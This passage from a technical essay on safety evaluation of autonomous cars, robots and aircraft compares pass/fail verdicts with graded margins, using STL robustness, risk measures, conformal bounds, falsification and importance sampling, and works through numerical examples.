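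A pass/fail record keeps the largest share of the information when the threshold is at the median. For normal data, that share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so the minimum loss is 36% (Fedorov, Mannino and Zhang, 2009, *Consequences of dichotomization*). This is close to the third of the data that Altman and Royston mention. Safety thresholds are usually far from the median, because a car that fails half of its runs can be judged unsafe without a statistical test.

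The evaluator rarely knows $\sigma$, so she has to estimate $z$ from the sample mean and the sample standard deviation $s$. The error in the mean contributes $1/n$ to the variance of her estimate. The error in $s$ contributes about $z^2/(2n)$, because a mistake about the spread matters more the further the threshold is from the mean. The total is $(1+z^2/2)/n$. Estimating $z$ from the pass/fail verdicts doesn't require $\sigma$, since the observed failure rate gives an estimate directly. The share of the information retained in the verdicts is therefore larger by a factor of $1+z^2/2$ than when $\sigma$ is known.

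| $z$ | Failure probability | Share kept, spread known | Share kept, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| −1 | 16% | 44% | 66% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 13% | 39% |
| −3 | 0.135% | 1.5% | 8% |

The loss grows in the tail because almost every verdict there is the same. At $z=-3$, about 739 of every 740 runs are safe, so one more safe verdict adds very little information, whereas the distances vary from run to run at any threshold. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020) describes a similar pattern in models that map disease prevalence, where a key factor in how much accuracy was lost was how far the threshold lay from the mean.

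### The loss in numbers of runs

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate the braking car's failure probability with a standard error of one fifth of its value, or 0.027 percentage points. If she counts failures, she needs $(1-p)/(0.2^2\,p)$ runs, which is about 18,500. If she fits a normal distribution to the distances and computes the area below zero, she needs about 1,480. If she already knows the spread of the distances, she needs about 270.

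Certifying a failure probability requires less precision than estimating it, so the savings are smaller. To certify a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence, with a 95% chance that the braking car passes, the evaluator needs 628 runs if she counts failures and allows up to two. If she instead fits a normal distribution, she requires the sample mean to be at least a certain multiple of the sample standard deviation, which statisticians call a one-sided tolerance limit.

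| Goal | Counting failures | Normal fit, spread estimated | Normal fit, spread known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 0.135% to within a fifth | 18,500 | 1,480 | 270 |
| Certify at most 1% | 628 | about 110 | 24 |

The advantage is smaller in the second row because the test has to tell the braking car apart from a car that fails in exactly 1% of runs. That car's mean is only 2.3 standard deviations from the threshold, so a pass/fail result keeps more of the information. Still, reducing the number of runs from 628 to 110 can make a test affordable on a real track.

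Medical statisticians also gain precision by assuming a shape for the distribution of their measurements. *Estimation of survival functions for events based on a continuous outcome* (2025) estimates the share of people who have not yet crossed a limit by fitting a distribution to their measurements instead of counting those who crossed it. In one example with a limit of 29 mmol/L and 37 people still at risk, the count gives a share of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.049. The fitted distribution gives 0.90, with a standard error of 0.038 from resampling the data or 0.025 from a formula. Both standard errors are smaller than the count's, but the estimate also differs, and the extra precision is useful only if the distribution has roughly the right shape.

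### What the assumed shape contributes

The 110-run test is valid only if the normal curve accurately describes the part of the distribution below zero, an assumption the binomial limit does not need. In 110 runs of the braking car, the evaluator expects 0.15 observations below zero, so she has almost no data to check the assumption.

The mean and standard deviation alone constrain this tail only loosely. By Cantelli's inequality, a margin with a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m can fall below zero with a probability of up to $1/(1+3^2)$, or 10%. If the margin is assumed to be normally distributed, the probability is 0.135%.

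The medical argument against dichotomising depends less on the assumed shape of the distribution. Erik answers the objection that real data are not always normal by saying that researchers can often transform them. If they don't, they can compare two groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the measurements and is about 95% as efficient as the t-test when the data are normal. This works because the trial compares where the bulk of each group lies, and every patient provides evidence about that. But the order of 110 safe stopping distances provides no evidence about how far the tail extends beyond the shortest one.

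**A heavier tail.** Suppose the margins follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same mean of 3 m and standard deviation of 1 m. It looks much like a normal curve near the middle but produces more extreme values. The car then fails in 0.66% of runs, but a normal curve fitted to enough runs to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately still gives 0.135%. An operator who relied on the fit and tolerated a failure rate of up to 0.5% would wrongly accept this car.

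**A second failure mode.** Errors in a trained network can cause a more serious problem, because they can produce runs that have nothing in common with the rest. Suppose that in 98.5% of runs the car behaves as before. In the other 1.5%, the network recognises the pedestrian late and the car stops 1 m beyond her position. The true failure probability is

$$0.015+0.985\times 0.00135\approx 0.0163,$$

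or 1.6%, which is above a tolerance of 1%. Over many runs, the mean margin is 2.94 m and the standard deviation 1.105 m. A normal curve with these values gives $z=-2.66$ and a failure probability of 0.39%.

More data do not correct this. After 3,000 runs, the evaluator would typically compute an upper limit of about 0.5% from the normal fit and certify the car, even though her own records would include about 49 collisions. Counting those collisions gives an upper limit of about 2.1%. With so many runs, she would probably notice the contradiction.

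With 110 runs, there is a 19% chance that she sees no late recognition. In that case, all her measurements come from the car's usual behaviour, and they pass the tolerance-limit test about 95% of the time. The unsafe car therefore gets its certificate at least 18% of the time, although the test is supposed to limit that risk to 5%. A normality test wouldn't help, because those 110 margins do follow a normal distribution. The same car passes the 628-run count about 0.2% of the time.

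The evaluator could treat the two kinds of run separately, counting late recognitions and fitting a normal curve to the margins in the remaining runs. Erik recommends something similar for medical outcomes with many zeros, such as seizure counts. If two separate processes are at work, he suggests comparing the share of patients with no seizures and then the number of seizures among the others. However, the evaluator would have to know that late recognition exists, and she would need a limit on how often it happens. If 110 runs contain none, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is 2.7%. To get that limit below 1%, she needs 299 runs without a late recognition, the same number that the zero-failure rule required.

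The normal fit therefore saves runs only for failures that develop gradually, when the car stops a little later each time conditions get worse. It can't replace the runs needed to discover abrupt failures. The fit is easier to justify when an evaluator has a physical reason to exclude a second mode, for example because braking distance depends only on speed and grip, than when the evaluator is testing a neural network on camera images.

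### Partial credit for robots

An evaluator can avoid most of the loss without recording exact measurements. Altman and Royston note that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. If the evaluator of the braking car recorded only whether the margin was below 2 m, from 2 to 3 m, from 3 to 4 m or above 4 m, she would keep about 88% of the information about the mean margin, compared with 1.5% if she recorded only pass or fail. Both figures assume that the margin is normally distributed and that she knows its spread.

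Robot researchers use a scale of this kind when they give partial credit for an unfinished task. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers comparing two *policies*, or trained controllers, usually record only success or failure, because continuous scores are often difficult to define. These comparisons usually use only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each trial.

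Snyder and colleagues' own test, STEP, gets as much information as possible from the pass/fail results. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, it looks up each policy's successes and the number of trials so far in a precomputed map, which gives one of three decisions: declare the first policy better, declare the second better, or continue. They construct the map so that the chance of wrongly declaring a new policy better stays below a chosen limit, whatever the two success rates are. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

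*Beyond Binary Success*, by several of the same researchers, extends sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1. Its test, N-SCORE, uses the betting construction described in the previous section, but the bet is now on the difference between two robots. If the old policy scores $r_0$ and the new one $r_1$, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

$$1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0),$$

where $\xi$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. At an error limit of 5%, a capital of 20 is again enough, this time to declare the new policy better.

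Partial credit helps when both policies fail but one completes more subtasks. Suppose the new policy completes five of six subtasks and the old one completes two. Under pass/fail scoring, both fail, so $r_1-r_0=0$ in the formula and the pair of trials provides no evidence. With partial credit, the difference is 0.5, and a bet of $\xi=0.5$ increases the capital by 25%.

The researchers tried this on existing recordings of robots doing household and workshop tasks, such as clearing a counter or slicing an apple. For each task, they compared a policy trained only on that task with a policy trained on many tasks and then adapted to it. Each run had a pass/fail result and a partial-credit score with six to eight possible values. The recordings covered five tasks in simulation, with at most 200 runs per policy and task, and five on physical robots, with at most 50.

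| Setting | Runs with partial credit (N-SCORE) | Runs with pass/fail (STEP) | Tasks decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 598 | 1,280 | 4 of 5 with either score |
| Physical robots | 286 | 376 | 4 of 5 with partial credit, 2 of 5 with pass/fail |

The totals cover both policies and all five tasks, so partial credit cut the runs per policy from 640 to 299 in simulation (53%) and from 188 to 143 on hardware (24%). Undecided tasks are counted at the maximum number of runs, which understates the difference. In the four simulated tasks that both tests decided, partial credit took 99 runs per policy and pass/fail took 440.

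The reduction in runs comes from the scores, not from a better test. N-SCORE needed 1,488 simulation runs on the pass/fail results alone, more than STEP needed. But the study made only ten comparisons, all between the same two kinds of policy, so the size of the reduction could be quite different for other robots.

The larger limitation for a safety evaluation is that N-SCORE with partial credit compares average progress and does not put an upper limit on a failure probability. A policy can make more progress on average without having a higher success rate. In the braking example, the old car stops 3 m short on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. Suppose a new car stops 3.2 m short on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 m. With enough runs, a comparison of means favours the new car, but its failure probability is 2.3%, about 17 times the old car's 0.135%.

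A commenter on Erik's post raised the same issue about medical data, where two groups have the same mean but different spreads. A cutoff away from the mean gives different proportions in the two groups, a difference the commenter called spurious. Erik replied that whether it is spurious is partly a matter of opinion. In a safety evaluation the difference is real, because the wider spread causes the extra collisions.

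The score also has to reflect harm. Partial credit in these recordings depends on how many subtasks the robot completes, all weighted equally. A robot that knocks over a glass loses credit only if the accident stops it from completing a subtask.

### Does a graded score separate robots better?

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the case for graded scores. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested six policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lifting a pot, packing a box or turning a valve. Besides success, it recorded progress through the stages of each task, collisions, dropped objects, the length of the robot's path and its jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes). Success rate separated the policies better than any other measure, in every task and at every level of difficulty. Progress and the number of times the robot hit itself came next.

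The result depends on how Wang and colleagues measured separation. They used the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of a measure across the policies divided by its mean. A low mean raises this number, and most policies in the study rarely succeeded. For lifting a pot, the six success rates were 44%, 2%, 6%, 52%, 8% and 0%, which gives a coefficient above 1. Expressing the same results as failure rates lowers the coefficient to about 0.3, although they separate the policies equally well.

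The coefficient also does not measure how much a policy's results vary from run to run, which determines how many runs an evaluator needs to tell two policies apart. N-SCORE reduces that number, so the two findings are compatible. *RoboEval* also includes cases where success rates cannot distinguish policies. In the tray-lifting task, three policies never succeeded, but their average progress ranged from 35% to 47%.

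The experiments show that a continuous measurement isn't necessarily useful. The number of steps a run took and the number of dropped objects differed little between policies. The most successful policy in each task was also the best in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures, so an evaluator who replaced success with one of these measures would often choose a different policy. In the box-packing task, two policies succeeded about equally often, in 54% and 48% of runs, but the first had four times as much jerk and a path 2.7 times as long.

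Jerk is an especially poor measure of control quality. The ACT policy moved with less jerk than human operators in all eight tasks. Yet the human recordings included only successful attempts, while ACT succeeded in at most 48% of its runs on any task. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower jerk to smoothing by the trained policy and to the many small corrections people make when steering a robot by hand.

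## Margin and severity: what the verdict leaves out

Suppose two controllers each hit the pedestrian in 1% of runs. Controller A has almost stopped the car, which hits her at 5 km/h, while controller B's car hits her at 50 km/h. Both have the same failure probability, so both get the same certificate. But kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 1,500 kg car has about 1.4 kJ of kinetic energy at impact under controller A and 145 kJ under controller B, a hundred times as much.

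The verdict also leaves out differences among the safe runs. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2021) compares six routes for a hospital robot that must make two deliveries on time and stay out of two areas where people may be. One route cuts through a forbidden area and fails, with a margin of −0.15. The other five pass, four with a margin of 0.25 and one with 0.01. The margin of that last route is closer to the failed route's than to those of the other four, but a pass/fail record groups it with the four.

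### Robustness: a margin for a whole formula

For a single comparison, the margin is a simple difference, such as the corridor robot's distance from people minus the required 0.5 m. *Robustness* extends this to a whole STL formula by replacing each logical operator with an operation on numbers. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the rules:

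| Part of the formula | Its margin |
|---|---|
| $x\ge c$ | $x-c$ |
| $x\le c$ | $c-x$ |
| not $\varphi$ | The margin of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | The smaller of the two margins |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | The larger of the two margins |
| always $\varphi$ | The smallest margin of $\varphi$ in the time window |
| eventually $\varphi$ | The largest margin of $\varphi$ in the time window |
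| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | For each possible switching time, the smaller of $\psi$'s margin then and $\varphi$'s lowest margin up to then; the largest of these results |

Suppose the corridor robot has to stay 0.5 m from people and also come within 0.3 m of the loading bay in 4 seconds:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(d\ge 0.5)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}(r\le 0.3).$$

| Time (s) | Distance to people $d$ (m) | $d-0.5$ | Distance to bay $r$ (m) | $0.3-r$ |
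|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | −3.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the third column, 0.3, and "eventually" takes the largest in the last column, 0.1. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness is 0.1 m. If the robot had been 0.4 m from someone at 2 seconds, the robustness would be −0.1 m.

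The sign of the margin gives the verdict, with positive meaning safe and negative meaning unsafe. A margin of zero is ambiguous because when $d$ is exactly 0.5 m, both "$d\ge 0.5$" and its negation have a margin of zero, although only the first is true.

The size of the robustness also indicates how far the signals can change without changing the verdict. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the signals, provided that the same holds for each comparison in the formula. In the example the multiple is 1, so both distances could be wrong by anything less than 0.1 m at every moment and the run would still be safe. The nearest trajectory with a different verdict may be further away than the robustness suggests, but never nearer.

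### What the number hides

The robustness of 0.1 m in the example describes how well the robot reached the loading bay. The closest approach to a person left a margin of 0.3 m, but that figure is lost because "and" keeps only the smallest margin. The same probably happens with the hospital robot. Four routes have the same margin of 0.25 although they pass the forbidden areas at different distances, which suggests that the delivery conditions determine it. Anyone who wants to know how close the robot came to people therefore needs to compute the margin for that condition separately.

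"And" also compares numbers that may have different units. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a simulated cart that balances a pole. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, so the margin at each moment is

$$\min\bigl(12-|\text{angle}|,\;2.4-|\text{position}|\bigr),$$

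the smaller of a number of degrees and a length. If the length is in metres, converting it to feet can change which condition decides the margin, and even which of two runs looks safer:

| | Angle left | Distance left | Margin with metres | Margin with feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2.0° | 1.0 m (3.3 ft) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Run 2 | 1.2° | 2.0 m (6.6 ft) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Changing the units doesn't change the verdicts, because it doesn't change the sign of any margin. Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units, but it assumes that using up a tenth of the permitted angle is as bad as using up a tenth of the permitted distance. Even with mixed units, the average robustness tracked how long the cart kept the pole up when Lin and colleagues varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. They also measured how closely the motion resembled that seen in training, and in many settings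 this resemblance fell sharply while the robustness stayed high.

Signals that are only 0 or 1 can also make robustness a poor measure of severity. In the pedestrian rule, $p$ is 1 while a pedestrian is on the road, and the car's speed $v$ has to fall to 0.1 m/s within three seconds. At each moment, the margin of "if $p\ge 1$, stop within 3 s" is the larger of $1-p$ and the highest value of $0.1-v$ in the next three seconds. If the car drives on at 12 m/s, this is the larger of 0 and −11.9, so a clear violation gets a robustness of exactly zero. Changing the condition to $p\ge 0.5$ leaves every verdict unchanged and lowers this robustness to −0.5, but a car that drives on at 2 m/s also gets −0.5. Safe runs are poorly separated too, since every car that stops completely for a pedestrian gets 0.1, whether it stops at once or just before the deadline.

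The word "robustness" can also mislead, because it describes one recorded trajectory rather than how much the world could change before the controller failed. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word for the second meaning and call the trajectory's number its "satisfaction value". In their version of the cart and pole, a controller keeps the pole up when each push has a force of 10 N but lets it fall when the force is 20 N. That limit can't be inferred from the margin of the 10 N run, because a different push changes every later state of the loop.

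### Counting how long a violation lasts

Because the margin for "always" depends only on the worst instant, a robot that comes 0.1 m too close to someone for a tenth of a second gets the same margin as one that follows them at that distance for 20 seconds. Several alternatives take time into account. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, which measures how far signals can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. This would help with the pedestrian rule, because a car that stops just before the deadline would get a small margin.

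*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) and *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) use averages to define robustness. A plain average over time would be dangerous on its own. If a robot stays 2 m from people for 59 seconds and then presses against someone for one second, its average margin over the 0.5 m limit is still about 1.47 m. A measure of duration has to add up the violation without letting the safe seconds cancel it.

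Aviation has such a measure. Two aircraft are "well clear" if neither is close enough to endanger the other. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives three conditions that together count as a loss of well clear for certain aircraft in cruise: the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally on their present courses, they are within 450 feet vertically, and their *modified tau*, roughly the time until they pass, is at most 35 seconds.

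Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, grade each loss of well clear with a *penetration integral*. Let $h$ be the predicted horizontal miss distance in feet, $a$ the vertical separation in feet, $\tau$ the modified tau in seconds and $\Delta t$ the time step. Then

$$\mathrm{PI}=\sum\min\!\left(\frac{4000-h}{4000},\,\frac{450-a}{450}\right)\frac{35-\tau}{35}\,\Delta t .$$

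The sum must include only moments when all three conditions hold, because otherwise two negative factors could multiply to a positive one and a harmless moment would count as a violation. Each fraction is the share of a limit that the aircraft have used up. The sum uses the smaller of the distance fractions because separation in one direction is enough to prevent a collision. Taking the smaller fraction is the robustness rule for "or" applied to "far apart horizontally or far apart vertically", with the sign reversed and the units divided out. The time factor gives more weight to moments when the aircraft are about to pass.

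A pass/fail count can record one loss of well clear in each of two encounters that differ greatly in severity. Suppose that in the first, two aircraft would pass 3,600 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, but one turns away after four seconds. The distance factor is 0.1, the time factor averages about 0.06, and the integral is about 0.02. In the second, the aircraft continue until they pass 1,000 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically. The distance factor is 0.75, the time factor rises from 0 to 1 over 35 seconds, and the integral is about 13. Tabassum and Bai treat integrals below 2 as benign and above 10 as significant.

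With the integral, a long, shallow loss can score higher than a short, deep one. Two aircraft that fly side by side at the same altitude, 3,600 feet apart, gain 0.1 per second once the time factor has reached 1, so after two minutes they reach 12, a significant loss. An aircraft that turns suddenly and passes another at 200 feet, also at the same altitude, gains at most 0.95 per second. If the encounter lasts eight seconds, the integral stays below 8, although the aircraft nearly collided. Tabassum and Bai count near mid-air collisions separately, so they don't rely on the integral alone.

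### Summarising the margins of many runs

A thousand runs give a thousand margins, and an operator needs to know about the lowest ones. One summary is a quantile, such as the 1% quantile, which 99% of runs reach or exceed. Financial analysts, who count losses as positive, call this the *value at risk*. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues point out in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) that a limit on this quantile is equivalent to a limit on a probability. Certifying that at most 1% of runs are unsafe therefore means certifying that the margin's 1% quantile is not negative. For the braking car, whose stopping margin has a mean of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, that quantile is 0.67 m.

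The *conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst share of runs. In the worst 1% of its approaches, the braking car stops 0.33 m short on average. This measure also distinguishes the controllers that hit the pedestrian at 5 and 50 km/h. If a run without a collision counts as an impact at 0 km/h, the 99th percentile of impact speed is 0 km/h for both controllers, but the average over the worst 1% is 5 km/h for controller A and 50 km/h for controller B.

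*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on the 2021 paper with the hospital robot and applies both measures to robustness. It reuses the six routes but makes the positions of the forbidden areas uncertain. Four routes shared a margin of 0.25 when the map was known, but that margin did not show which of them could tolerate a mistake in the map. Once the positions are uncertain, the margin guaranteed at the 95% level falls to about zero for one of the four routes and about 0.18 for two, and stays at 0.25 for the other.

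They also tested four neural networks that steer a simulated car through a double left turn at 20 km/h, with 1,000 runs each. The starting position and heading varied, and there was random noise in the steering. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of its path. The two best networks were one trained to imitate a conventional controller and one trained with a *barrier function*, a mathematical description of the safe states:

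| Network | Runs that failed | Mean margin | Margin that 95% of runs reach (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.5% | about 0.43 m | at least −0.46 m |
| Barrier function | 13.7% | about 0.56 m | at least −1.13 m |

The barrier network has the better mean, although it failed more than five times as often, because it kept closer to the path in most runs and strayed far from it in a few. All its failures came from breaking the limit in the first ten seconds of the drive.

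Another rule required the car to turn back towards its path within two seconds if it was more than 1.25 m off. Both networks passed all 1,000 runs, but the imitation network had the larger margin at the 90% level (0.54 against 0.44) and the smaller one at the 95% level (0.13 against 0.32). The choice of quantile therefore decides which network looks safer. These margins also combine metres with radians, so their size depends on the units.

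The conditional value at risk is much harder to bound from data than a quantile. No number of safe runs can rule out a very rare event that is arbitrarily bad, so Lindemann and colleagues first clip the margins to a fixed range from $a$ to $b$. With $N$ runs, a risk level $\beta$ and an error probability $\delta$, they then add

$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{N(1-\beta)}}$$

to the observed average of the worst costs. For the imitation network, the resulting limits on the average margin in the worst 15% of runs were −1.4 m and 2.4 m. The clipped margins could only lie between −1.25 m and 2.25 m, so the calculation gave no information, and Lindemann and colleagues dropped the measure for their other rules. With the same range and 99% confidence, getting the added term down to 0.1 m for the worst 1% would take about 3.5 million runs. Clipping also removes differences in severity. If an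 evaluator clips impact speeds at 30 km/h, a collision at 50 km/h counts the same as one at 30.

### A margin statement from the same 299 runs

The runs that support a pass/fail certificate are also enough to bound a quantile of the margin. Suppose an evaluator makes 299 independent runs from one scenario distribution and records the smallest margin, $m$. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of future runs from that distribution will have a margin of $m$ or more, however the margins are distributed.

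To prove this, let $M$ be the margin of a new run and choose a level $q$ such that

$$P(M<q)\le 0.01\le P(M\le q).$$

Every distribution has such a level, its 1% quantile. If $m\le q$, the chance that a future run falls below $m$ is at most $P(M<q)$, which is at most 1%, so the statement is true. It can be false only if $m>q$, which means that all 299 margins were above $q$. Each run has a chance of at most 99% of being above $q$, so the chance that all of them are is at most

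$$0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495 .$$

This is the same calculation as in the zero-failure rule, with $q$ in place of the safety threshold. The same argument applies to the second-smallest margin in 473 runs and the third-smallest in 628, the test sizes that allow one and two failures.

With this result, the evaluator can distinguish the two cars that earned the same certificate at the start of the previous section. At least 99% of future approaches will stop at least about 4 m short for one car and about 1 cm short for the other. The result also applies to tests with failures. If the worst of 299 runs overshoots by 0.2 m, the car does not earn the 1% certificate, but the evaluator can still state that at least 99% of future approaches will overshoot by no more than 0.2 m.

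Although the operator must fix the specification before anyone sees the results, the evaluator may read the level $m$ off them. The proof still holds because she has fixed the signal and the procedure ("take the smallest of 299") in advance. She may not try several signals and report only the one that looks best. To get levels for five signals that all hold at once with 95% confidence, she can divide the permitted error equally among them, which raises the number of runs to 459.

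A level that depends on a single run is usually pessimistic. For the braking car, the smallest of 299 margins is typically about 0.17 m, well below the true 1% quantile of 0.67 m. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator could use the 84th-smallest margin, which is typically about 0.6 m. Lindemann and colleagues' quantile bound would need at least 18,445 runs to give any finite level for 99% of runs at 95% confidence, because it covers every quantile at once. They mention order statistics (the margins sorted by size) as an alternative.

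The statement sets no limit on how bad the worst 1% of runs can be. If controllers A and B are each tested 299 times, each has about a 95% chance of at least one collision, and the impact speed indicates how bad a collision can be. The tests would probably not reveal that a controller causes a fatal crash once in 10,000 runs.

### Conformal bounds

*Conformal prediction* uses the same idea of ranking to put an interval around a predicted margin. Fan and colleagues train a fast model to predict a run's robustness from its starting conditions. They compare its predictions with the true robustness in $n$ runs held out of training and sort the errors by size. To cover a new run with probability $1-\varepsilon$, they use the error at rank $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. The new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors, so it exceeds this one with probability at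 most $\varepsilon$. They call a region of starting conditions safe if the resulting interval is positive throughout the region, and unsafe if it is negative throughout. If the interval includes zero, the region's status is unknown, and they split the region and try again.

A plain conformal bound needs only 99 runs for 99% coverage, instead of the 299 needed for a certificate with a stated confidence, because its guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of runs that the evaluator might have drawn. In the simplest case, she uses the smallest of 99 margins as a lower limit, and the next run has a 1% probability of falling below it. But for about 37% of such sets, more than 1% of future runs would fall below the limit. The certificate's stated confidence limits the probability of drawing such a set.

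Lin and colleagues use a version that works even when conditions change during a run. Their monitor predicts the robustness of the next few seconds for a small race car among fixed obstacles and for a simulated one among moving obstacles. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it after each success. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.01, the actual rate over 10,000 predictions is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it applies to the average over time, so misses could still cluster in the seconds before a crash.

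Margins also help apply simulator results to a real machine. Qin and colleagues compare two systems under the same inputs and bound the distance between their trajectories. Suppose 99% of simulated runs exceed the required distance from people by at least 0.5 m, and in 98% of paired runs the simulated and real distances never differ by more than 0.3 m. Then at least 97% of real runs exceed the required distance by at least 0.2 m. Verdicts alone don't allow this inference, because a simulated run may have passed by only 1 cm.

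### The case for the bit

Margins are therefore cheap to keep and often informative, but it doesn't follow that an operator should base the decision on a graded score. The judgement of how much worse one harm is than another can decide the result. Lindemann and colleagues allow for this by letting the user convert the margin into a cost with any increasing function, for example an amount of money. Their mathematics works for all such functions, so it can't help to choose one. Consider two cars that each hit the pedestrian in 1% of runs:

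| | Car C: all impacts at 20 km/h | Car D: 0.8% of runs at 5 km/h, 0.2% at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean impact speed over all runs | 0.20 km/h | 0.14 km/h |
| Mean squared speed (proportional to energy) | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Car D is better if harm grows in proportion to speed, and car C is better if it grows in proportion to energy. Injury risk isn't exactly proportional to either, and its relation to speed would differ between a child and an adult.

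A mean also lets many small gains outweigh a death. Suppose a software update makes the car stop 10 cm earlier in 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, but in the remaining one the car doesn't brake and travels 20 m past the pedestrian's position, where before it stopped 3 m short. The gains add up to about 1,000 m and the loss is 23 m, so the mean margin improves by almost 10 cm. The extra distance does little for people who were already safe, and one person is probably dead. Under a pass/fail rule, extra clearance in a safe run doesn't count, so it can't offset a collision.

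An operator can include severity and still avoid such trades by setting several thresholds, each with its own tolerance. She might accept contact of any kind in 1% of runs, contact above 10 km/h in 0.1% and contact above 30 km/h in 0.01%. Choosing these limits is still a value judgement, but she makes it publicly before the test, and outsiders can check the limits. The drawback is that low tolerances require many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the 0.01% limit is met takes about 30,000 runs with no contact above 30 km/h.

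## Finding and counting rare failures with graded measurements

Counting failures takes many runs when they are rare. Estimating the braking car's failure probability $p$ to within a fifth of its value takes about 18,500 runs. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, so a car that fails once in a million runs needs 25 million.

The evaluator could search for failures instead of waiting for them, but she can't tell from verdicts alone where to look. The braking car makes about 740 runs on average before its first collision, and every verdict until then is "safe". She can use the margins to guide the search, because conditions in which the car stopped 1 m short are a better place to look than those in which it stopped 4 m short. Several methods choose the next runs this way but still report a pass/fail result at the end, either an unsafe run or a failure probability.

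### Falsification

A falsification program tries to minimise the robustness, which is the margin of the whole formula. It simulates a scenario, computes the robustness, changes the scenario, and repeats until the robustness is negative.

Suppose a pedestrian is 30 m ahead and a simulated car starts braking after half a second. With speed $v$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, its stopping margin is $30-0.5v-v^2/(2\cdot 9.81\,\mu)$. The program doesn't know this formula and sees only the results:

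| Speed (m/s) | Friction | Margin (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7 | 13.5 | Safe |
| 14 | 0.7 | 8.7 | Safe |
| 14 | 0.5 | 3.0 | Safe |
| 15 | 0.5 | −0.4 | Unsafe |

The first three verdicts are the same, but the falling margin shows that each change moved the system closer to failure. Real searches have many more inputs and use general optimisation algorithms such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a scenario with a larger margin to escape a dead end.

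The scenario with the lowest robustness may be very unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that an oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, so a search can nearly always find some collision. Their method instead uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. A second version looks for encounters in which the new system fails and its predecessor does not, which is useful for checking a software update.

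Corso and colleagues describe a simple way to find a failure and then look for more plausible ones. The program searches for the scenario with the lowest score. A safe scenario's score is its robustness, and an unsafe scenario's score is minus its probability density.

Falsification doesn't measure how often the system fails, because the program chose the scenarios. It also tends to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator has to correct for how the runs were chosen.

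### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction with weights. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability density of scenario $x$ under the scenario distribution. The evaluator draws scenarios from another density $q(x)$, the *proposal*, which favours dangerous conditions. With $Z_i=1$ for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, she computes

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,Z_i .$$

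A scenario that she draws fifty times too often counts one fiftieth as much. On average the result is exactly $p$, because $q$ cancels:

$$\int q(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,Z(x)\,dx=\int \pi(x)\,Z(x)\,dx=p .$$

The proposal must give every possible failure some chance of being drawn.

Suppose 1% of scenarios are rainy nights, and the car fails in 10% of those and never otherwise, so $p=0.1\%$. In 1,000 plain runs, the evaluator expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If she does half the runs on rainy nights, each of those runs has a weight of $0.01/0.5=0.02$. She expects about 50 failures, which would give an estimate of $50\times0.02/1000=0.1\%$, with a relative standard error of about 14%.

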